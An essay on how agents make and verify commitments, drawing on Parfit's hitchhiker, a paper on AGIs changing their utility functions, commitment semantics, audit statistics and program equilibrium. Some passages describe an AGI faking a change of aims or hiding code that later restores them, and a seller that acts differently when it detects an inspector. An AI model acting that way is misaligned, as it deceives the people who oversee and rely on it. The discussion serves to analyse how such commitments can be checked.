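So far, a designer has known the reason for the rule and left it out of the agent. Selection can produce the same result without a designer. A puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates this. A driver offers to rescue a hitchhiker who is dying in the desert in return for payment in town, but only if the driver predicts that the hitchhiker will pay. Once in town, the hitchhiker has already been rescued and can only lose by paying.

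Let the rescue be worth 1,000 and the payment be 100, and let the driver predict correctly with probability *p*. A hitchhiker who would pay is rescued with probability *p* and keeps 900, for an average of 900*p*. A hitchhiker who wouldn't pay gets a ride only if the driver makes a mistake, for an average of 1,000(1 − *p*). Paying does better if

900*p* > 1,000(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1,000/1,900 ≈ 0.53.

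| Accuracy of the prediction | Average for those who pay | Average for those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 450 | 500 |
| 0.6 | 540 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 810 | 100 |
| 1 | 900 | 0 |

The driver needs to be right only slightly more than half the time. A higher price raises this threshold, and at a price of 900 the driver would have to be right about 91% of the time.

Suppose that hitchhikers leave offspring in proportion to these averages, and that the offspring inherit the habit of paying or not paying. With an accuracy of 0.9, the ratio of payers to non-payers grows by a factor of 8.1 each generation. If payers start at 1% of the population, they make up about 84% after three generations. A hitchhiker with only the rule "pay after a rescue" does as well as one who understands the calculation.

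The 2010 post *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* uses this puzzle to explain moral intuitions. In its version, the driver is Omega, a superbeing that predicts perfectly and asks for one cent. The post calls such situations "Parfitian filters" because only agents that decide the right way get through them. It treats natural selection as another one. Parents who didn't care for their children would leave few descendants, so the people alive today mostly come from parents who did.

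The post argues that an action can therefore be worth taking even if it causes no future benefit, and that people experience such actions as something they "should" do. As support, it discusses experiments that Joshua Greene reviewed in his dissertation. Participants justified a moral judgement by pointing to a harm that could not occur in the case the experimenters had designed. They often kept to their judgement and said they just knew the act was wrong. Greene interprets this as poor reasoning, but the post suggests that people may have inherited a useful rule without its reason. It adds that not everyone who appeals to principle is acting well.

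The experiments fit the post's explanation, but they also fit others. For example, people could hold to a rule because their parents taught it to them, even if the rule had never been useful.

The first commenter objected that the post makes the hitchhiker's way of deciding needlessly strange. On this view, people evolved to dislike breaking promises and to be bad at lying. The hitchhiker promises to pay, and the driver judges from body language that the promise is probably sincere. In town, the hitchhiker pays because breaking the promise would feel worse than losing the money. Ordinary decision theory explains every step, because the hitchhiker values keeping their word.

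The author replied that a hitchhiker who pays may value honesty, or may care only about themselves but take into account benefits that paying doesn't cause. The author considers the second explanation simpler because both assume that selection shaped how people decide, but the first also assumes that the hitchhiker values honesty.

That claim is open to doubt, because the unusual way of deciding could take as long to describe as the value it replaces. Observing the hitchhiker pay won't resolve this either, because preferences are generally hard to infer from behaviour. But both sides accept that selection can favour keeping a promise even if the agent doesn't represent why doing so is beneficial. A hitchhiker who values honesty represents keeping their word as a goal, but need not represent getting rescued as one.

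Another commenter raised a more serious problem for anyone relying on such agents. A hitchhiker who fools the driver and then doesn't pay gets 1,000, which is more than an honest one gets. Evolution is often an arms race between signals and fakes, so selection may favour better liars. The figures above avoid this problem by assuming the driver predicts both types equally well. If non-payers learned to fool the driver 95% of the time while payers still got a ride 90% of the time, non-payers would average 950 and payers 810.

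### Why an agent may gain by making its aims observable

The hitchhiker's honesty is useful only because the driver can detect it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) extends this point to an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can change its own aims. The paper argues that the AGI may benefit from changing them if other agents can at least partly see the change and will treat the AGI better as a result.

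In their example, an AGI promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. Suppose her being nice is worth 10 to the AGI and giving the reward reduces that by 3. Once she has been nice, the AGI gets 10 if it breaks the promise and 7 if it keeps it. Alice foresees this and isn't nice, so the AGI gets 0. But if the AGI visibly changes its aims so that breaking its word lowers its payoff by 5, breaking the promise is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and keeping it is worth 7. Alice can now trust the promise, and the AGI ends up with 7 even by its original standards.

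The AGI cannot keep its old aims and just act as if it had the new ones, because with its old aims it would have no reason to pay once Alice had been nice. Alice responds to the aims the AGI will have at that point, so she has to see that they have changed.

A reputation for honesty can sometimes have the same effect without changing the agent's aims, but Miller and colleagues say that it will fail if a single betrayal is profitable enough. It also works less well for an agent that can rewrite itself, because the agent could win back trust after a betrayal by changing its aims. Once others know that the agent could make itself honest, its failure to do so becomes evidence against it.

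Complete honesty can still be a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if they don't know which it is, they only raid the fields. An AGI that can't lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. With losses of 100 for destruction and 10 for a raid, the honest AGI loses 50 on average, while an AGI known to be capable of lying always loses 10. A rule that covers only deliveries avoids much of this disadvantage, because it leaves the seller free to keep quiet about its stock or finances.

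An AGI could make its aims observable by showing its code or by rewriting the code so that others can understand it more easily. Miller and colleagues also suggest that a group of AGIs could submit their code to a program that reveals only their aims. Miller and colleagues expect an AGI's actions to reveal its aims too, though the same actions can fit many different aims. The shop robot's rule is easier for a customer to check because that requires only records of payments and deliveries.

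These arguments rest on examples from game theory, not on experiments with real systems, and they apply only to agents that care how others treat them. Miller and colleagues accept that an AGI that quickly became the most powerful agent around would probably not change its aims for this reason. Unlike such an AGI, a shop robot with a bare delivery rule doesn't weigh whether honesty still benefits it, so it would keep the rule even if it no longer needed its customers, as long as nobody changed its program.

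Agents that do weigh the benefits have a reason to cheat. An AGI best serves its old aims if others wrongly believe it has changed them. Miller and colleagues therefore expect others to demand evidence that is hard to fake. Even a real change might not last, because the AGI could hide a program that later restores its old aims. The people who sell agents have a similar incentive, since the owner of the shop robot could show customers the delivery rule and run a different program.

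## Checking the commitment rule from outside

Reading the shop robot's delivery rule doesn't tell a customer whether the robot follows it. But the customer can see payments and deliveries, and so can check a promise about them. If "I will deliver by Thursday" means only that the seller intends to deliver, a customer whose parcel never arrives cannot show that the seller broke the promise, because the customer can't observe the seller's intentions.

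### Why the standard has to be public

Agents from different designers need to agree on what their messages mean. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body, developed a standard that defined messages by the beliefs and intentions of the agents exchanging them. Munindar Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, argues that such definitions cannot bind agents that serve different interests and come from independent designers. (He is not the Singh who worked with Durfee.)

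Singh requires, among other things, that a definition be verifiable, so that someone can determine whether an agent is acting in accordance with it. For a customer, this means an independent observer must be able to do so without examining the agent's internals. Beliefs and intentions fail this test. Singh adds that, under current theories, even someone who knows how an agent works cannot uniquely determine its beliefs and intentions.

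He also objects that communication is public while mental states are private. Raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid, and pressing "submit" on a shopping website authorises a card payment, whatever the person had in mind.

Singh therefore defines messages by *social commitments*, which one agent has to another and which begin and end through public events. Cohen and Levesque instead use "commitment" to mean an agent's persistence with its own goal. A shop robot that drops an order because of a faulty sensor may have kept to its own strategy, but it has broken its commitment to the customer.

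Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Singh argues that a promise makes three claims, each of which commits the speaker and needs a different check:

- The parcel will arrive. Anyone can check this at the customer's door.
- The seller sincerely intends to deliver it. An observer would have to infer this from the seller's other messages and actions, which is unreliable without strong assumptions about how the seller works.
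- The seller is in a position to make the promise. Here an observer can appeal to an authority, such as the marketplace where the sale takes place.

An observer who knows the public meaning of each message can keep a record of who owes what to whom, even if the agents don't follow a fixed script. For example, a seller who promises a parcel before anyone has asked for one has the same commitment as if the customer had requested it first.

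### The states of a commitment

Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, write a social commitment as

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent).

The debtor commits to the creditor that the consequent will come about if the antecedent does. The shop's rule gives

C(seller, customer, payment, delivery within two days of payment).

Suppose the seller offers three parcels on day 0, each to a different customer, and the offers lapse at the end of day 5. An observer with the seller's log can work out the state of each commitment:

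| Day | Event | Parcel 12 | Parcel 13 | Parcel 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The seller makes the offers | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| 1 | Payment for parcel 12 | Detached | Conditional | Conditional |
| 2 | Delivery of parcel 12 | Satisfied | Conditional | Conditional |
| 4 | Payment for parcel 13 | Satisfied | Detached | Conditional |
| 5 | The day ends without payment for parcel 14 | Satisfied | Detached | Expired |
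| 6 | The day ends without delivery of parcel 13 | Satisfied | Violated | Expired |

A commitment is *conditional* until the antecedent comes true and *detached* afterwards, when the debtor owes the consequent unconditionally. Delivery on day 2 discharges the commitment for parcel 12. The commitment for parcel 13 is violated at the end of day 6, because "delivered by day 6" can no longer become true, and it stays violated even if the parcel arrives on day 7. Without the deadline, lateness alone would not violate the commitment.

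Either party can also end a commitment early. If the seller cancels parcel 13 on day 3, before payment, the commitment is *terminated* and the seller has done nothing wrong. Cancelling it on day 5, after payment, is a violation. The customer can release the seller at either time, which also terminates the commitment. If the seller delivers before the customer pays, the commitment is satisfied, although the antecedent never came true. The seller's commitment doesn't create one for the customer, so a customer who ignores the offer of parcel 14 hasn't violated any commitment.

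Telang and colleagues' scheme also lets the debtor suspend a commitment, which makes it *pending*. This could be a loophole, because only a detached commitment can be violated. A seller who is late with parcel 13 could suspend the order on day 6 and leave it suspended. A marketplace could prevent this by requiring the customer's consent to any suspension.

Some commitments are to keep a condition true rather than to bring it about once. In *Maintenance commitments* (2023), Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith give the example of a gardener who commits to keeping a lawn green. They count restoring the condition as part of maintaining it, because otherwise a single brown patch would violate the commitment even if the gardener restored the lawn within a week. An observer checking the commitment therefore needs a deadline for restoring the condition, as it would for a commitment to deliver something.

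### Rules that connect private goals with public commitments

An observer can follow the log without knowing why the seller made any of these offers. For the designer of the seller, Telang and colleagues provide rules that connect its private goals to its public commitments. The main ones work as follows in the shop:

- *Entice*: the seller wants 20 in the till and cannot get it alone, so it commits to delivering a parcel if the customer pays 20.
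- *Detach*: the customer wants the parcel, so she adopts the goal of paying.
- *Deliver*: once she has paid, the seller adopts the goal of delivering.
- *Withdraw offer*: if the seller's goal fails or the seller drops it, the seller cancels any offer that served only that goal.
- *Give up*: a customer with no goal that would lead to payment releases the seller. A seller with no goal that would lead to delivery cancels the commitment, even if this violates it.

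Payment achieves the goal that led the seller to make the offer. If the seller considered only that goal, it would have no reason to send the parcel. The deliver rule gives it a new goal, which comes from the commitment.

The shop robot needs only the deliver rule, because its owner has already made the offer. The customer's log is the same whether the goal behind the offer is in the robot or only in the owner's mind.

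Telang and colleagues prove that these rules keep an agent's goals and commitments in step. They call an agent *coherent* when, for example, it has an active goal of delivering whatever it owes. If an agent follows the rules, it will eventually become coherent again after any lapse, provided that:

- no goal or commitment switches back and forth between states forever;
- every goal and commitment eventually reaches a final state.

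An agent can be coherent and still violate its commitment, as a seller does when it cancels a paid order and drops the goal of delivering it. Telang and colleagues note that a debtor may be better off accepting the sanctions than keeping its commitment. They need stronger assumptions about the agents and their environment to show that all the agents can achieve their original goals.

A designer can choose which rules to adopt, but the states of a commitment are the same for everyone. A customer can therefore judge two sellers by the same log even if the sellers reason in different ways. This requires the customer and each seller to agree on what has happened, and both papers assume they do.

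### When the parties cannot see the same events

Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues start *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols* with a sale over the counter. The client pays and the shopkeeper hands over the goods. Each sees both events, so each can tell whether the other has kept their commitments.

If a courier takes the goods to the client's home, the shopkeeper no longer sees the delivery. The client knows when the commitment has been kept, but the shopkeeper, who owes the delivery, cannot check. If the client falsely complains that nothing arrived, the shopkeeper has no observation to contradict the complaint.

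The usual remedy is a tracking service, where the courier reports the delivery. Baldoni and colleagues treat this report as a commitment too. The courier commits to the truth of "the parcel has arrived" and is liable if it is false. The shopkeeper, who trusts the courier, can then mark the order as discharged.

They distinguish two standards for such arrangements. An arrangement is *strictly verifiable* if the parties can observe the events that detach and discharge each commitment. It is *weakly verifiable* if the debtor accepts that the commitment has become detached and the creditor accepts that it has been discharged, based on observation or the word of someone they trust. Home delivery with a courier usually meets only the weaker standard, because the shopkeeper would have to accompany the courier to observe the delivery.

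Weak verifiability depends on trust. If the courier leaves the parcel at the wrong house and reports a delivery, the shopkeeper's record will show a discharged commitment even though the client has no parcel. The client can find the error by checking the doorstep, but a judge would have to choose between the courier's statement and the client's. A photograph or signature would help, because the judge could examine it.

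Combining arrangements can also destroy verifiability. The shopkeeper and the client both see the payment, and the courier and the client both see the delivery. Neither arrangement is a problem on its own, but in the combined transaction the shopkeeper's commitment depends on an event outside the shop. Baldoni and colleagues prove that even two weakly verifiable arrangements can combine into one that is not. To fix this, they identify each relevant event that some participant can't see and have a participant who does see it report it to the others. Everyone must also agree to accept these reports as conclusive.

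### When the trigger never occurs

A commitment that is never detached provides no evidence about whether the debtor would keep it. Suppose the shop also promises a refund within five days if a parcel arrives broken. After 300 sales without a broken parcel, the shop has a perfect record on deliveries, but its refund promise is still untested.

An auditor can sometimes create the trigger, for instance by ordering a parcel, breaking its contents and asking for a refund, but this is not always acceptable. Telang and colleagues mention an insurer that commits to paying a driver's medical bills after an accident, and an auditor should not injure a driver to test that commitment. An observer can look at the insurer's past claims instead, but a new insurer has none.

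### How much a clean record proves

The calculation for a robot that passes 300 random tests also limits how often an agent breaks a rule. After *n* triggered cases without a violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate *p* comes from

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 300 cases this again gives about 1%. The bound changes as follows with more cases or with a violation:

| Triggered cases | Violations | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
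|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose 300 parcels went out in ten van loads, and the parcels in each load either all arrived on time or were all late. The observer then has only ten independent cases, and the bound rises to about 26%.

Future cases must also resemble past ones. A seller could deliver 300 parcels worth 20 each and then disappear with the payment for one worth 10,000. The record gives a customer good reason to order another cheap parcel, but much less reason to order an expensive one.

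The bound also fails if the agent behaves differently when someone is watching. Suppose a seller recognises an inspector's test orders and always delivers them, but takes the money for 2% of ordinary orders without delivering anything. The inspector will never find a violation by placing test orders. If the inspector waits until the deadlines have passed and asks 300 randomly chosen customers whether their parcels arrived, the chance of finding no violation is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. The seller can't give these orders special treatment because it doesn't know in advance which ones the inspector will choose. But it can change its behaviour once it learns that such checks have begun, so the result may not apply to periods without them.

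### Why compliance does not reveal the goal behind it

A clean record is evidence that the seller reliably meets the subgoal of delivering paid orders. Many goals could lie behind that subgoal. For example, the seller may value honesty or may only want customers to return.

Suppose sending a parcel costs 5, each later sale brings a profit of 15, and a customer returns with probability *q* after a successful delivery but never after a failed one. For a seller that cares only about repeat custom, the expected profit from future sales to that customer is

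15(*q* + *q*² + *q*³ + …) = 15*q*/(1 − *q*).

The value of future sales exceeds the cost of 5 if *q* is above 1/4. In a town where nine in ten customers return, future sales are worth 135, so the seller has a strong reason to deliver. The honest seller also delivers, so the two sellers' logs look the same.

The two sellers may behave differently only at the last sale, when *q* is 0. The honest seller still sends the parcel, while the other keeps it and saves 5. This test works only if the seller knows that the sale is its last, because a seller that closes unexpectedly will have made its last delivery expecting more sales.

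If a seller delivered a parcel knowing that the sale was its last, that would rule out repeat business as its only motive, but it would not prove that the seller is honest. The seller might fear a fine, or it might be a robot following its delivery rule. A single delivery could also be a mistake by a seller that meant to keep the parcel.

The customer often doesn't need to know the seller's motive. Telang and colleagues leave penalties to the organisation in which the parties trade, such as a marketplace that closes the accounts of people who break commitments. Closing an account doesn't deter a seller that is about to leave anyway, but a deposit that the seller forfeits for failing to deliver does. With a deposit of 10, even a seller that cares only about money will spend 5 to send its last parcel. The deposit makes the subgoal more reliable, but it also makes the motive even harder to detect,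 because both sellers now deliver every time.

### Reading the program instead of the record

A log records only what has already happened. Someone who could read the seller's program might learn, before paying for anything, what it would do at its last sale or after a broken parcel. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever break a given rule, but an inspector can check every case if the program is simple enough.

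The economist's model of this situation is *open-source game theory*, where programs read one another's source code before they act. Suppose a buyer and a seller must choose at the same time whether to pay and whether to send. The buyer values the parcel at 30, the price is 20, and supplying the parcel costs the seller 5:

| | Seller sends | Seller does not send |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | Buyer +10, seller +15 | Buyer −20, seller +20 |
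| Buyer does not pay | Buyer +30, seller −5 | 0 for both |

Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so without a way to commit they don't trade. Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs can cooperate in this situation. Both sides submit the same program, which compares the other side's source code with its own, cooperates if the two match, and otherwise refuses. If one side submits a different program, the other side's program refuses, so the side that deviated gets at most 0. Neither can gain by changing its program alone, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*.

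Requiring an exact match is fragile. An extra space doesn't change how a program behaves, but it makes the other program refuse to trade with it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that look for a mathematical proof of what the other will do. One of them, DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), searches all proofs up to a certain length and cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. If its method of checking proofs is sound, no program can exploit it. However, it also defects against programs that would cooperate but whose code is too tangled to analyse.

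When two copies of DUPOC meet, both cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. A short proof that the two programs cooperate would cause them to cooperate, and the proof system can verify this connection. The theorem then guarantees that a proof of cooperation exists, so both programs find it. Each program seems to be waiting for the other, and when Critch and colleagues put this case to about 100 computer science students and academics, around 95% predicted that the search for a proof would fail.

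The same reasoning can lead to the opposite result. CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") looks friendlier than DUPOC because it cooperates by default. But if the limit on proof length is high enough, two copies of CUPOD each find a proof that the other will defect, so both defect. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD cooperates when proofs are limited to ten characters, because it can't find the obvious proof, but finds it and defects when the limit is a billion.

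These results show that someone can have the complete source code of two short programs and still predict their behaviour wrongly. The results also depend on searching through all possible proofs, which takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proofs. Critch and colleagues expect that better search methods could make such programs practical.

The forum post *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that future learned AI systems may be as opaque as human brains, in which case access to their code would not reveal what they will do. An agent could make itself easier to read, but it might first change something in its surroundings that would later help it break its word. Whoever inspects the program also has to know that it is the one running and that nobody will replace it after the sale.

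Monitoring events avoids these problems because it needs no access to the program. But it is slow to detect rare violations, and it reveals a violation only after it has harmed someone. A customer making one large purchase therefore has more to gain from reading the seller's program than a marketplace that can observe thousands of small sales.

### What agents gain and risk when others can trust their commitments

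Agents can make agreements that would otherwise fail if others can trust their commitments. The forum post compares this with relations between states, which may arm themselves and monitor one another because neither side can bind itself to peace. AI systems with better ways to commit could avoid some of that waste. The post also considers a shared arbitrator that would verify commitments for agents unable to understand one another. The arbitrator would need far more computing power than the agents it examines, and running it may take more resources than the agreements are worth.

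In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) of the Center on Long-Term Risk study how agents might share private information as well as make commitments. They imagine two countries in a dispute over territory. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong. If it thinks this unlikely, it makes an offer that a strong country 2 will reject, leading to a war that both could have avoided if country 2 had been able to prove its strength.

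Country 2 could invite inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Suppose country 1 gains 4 from a sneak attack on the right place and loses 6 from one on the wrong place. Without an inspection, it would have to guess, for an average payoff of (4 − 6)/2 = −1, so it doesn't try a sneak attack. After an inspection, it would know where to attack and gain 4. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and war follows.

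DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side make its disclosure conditional on the other side's commitments. Country 2 would reveal its strength only if the other country had committed to divide peacefully and not to exploit the weak point. They prove that agents with these abilities can reach any feasible outcome that gives each agent at least as much as it could expect if the others tried to punish it. They also state that current systems lack these abilities.

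A shop has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it lets customers read its program to prove that it will deliver, they may also learn the lowest price it would accept.

The post also warns that credible commitments make threats more effective. Suppose a robot's rule is to block a neighbouring shop's entrance unless the neighbour pays it 50 by Friday. Blocking the entrance would cost the robot 30 and the neighbour 100. If the robot could reconsider on Saturday, it would have no immediate reason to spend the 30, so the neighbour might refuse to pay. But if the neighbour can verify that the robot will follow its rule, paying 50 is cheaper than losing 100, and the robot spends nothing.

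This rule has a trigger, a required result and a deadline, so outsiders can check it as easily as they can check the delivery rule. A marketplace could refuse to certify threats, but it would need a way to recognise them. A seller that withholds a parcel until the customer pays also makes the customer worse off for not paying, yet few people would call that extortion.
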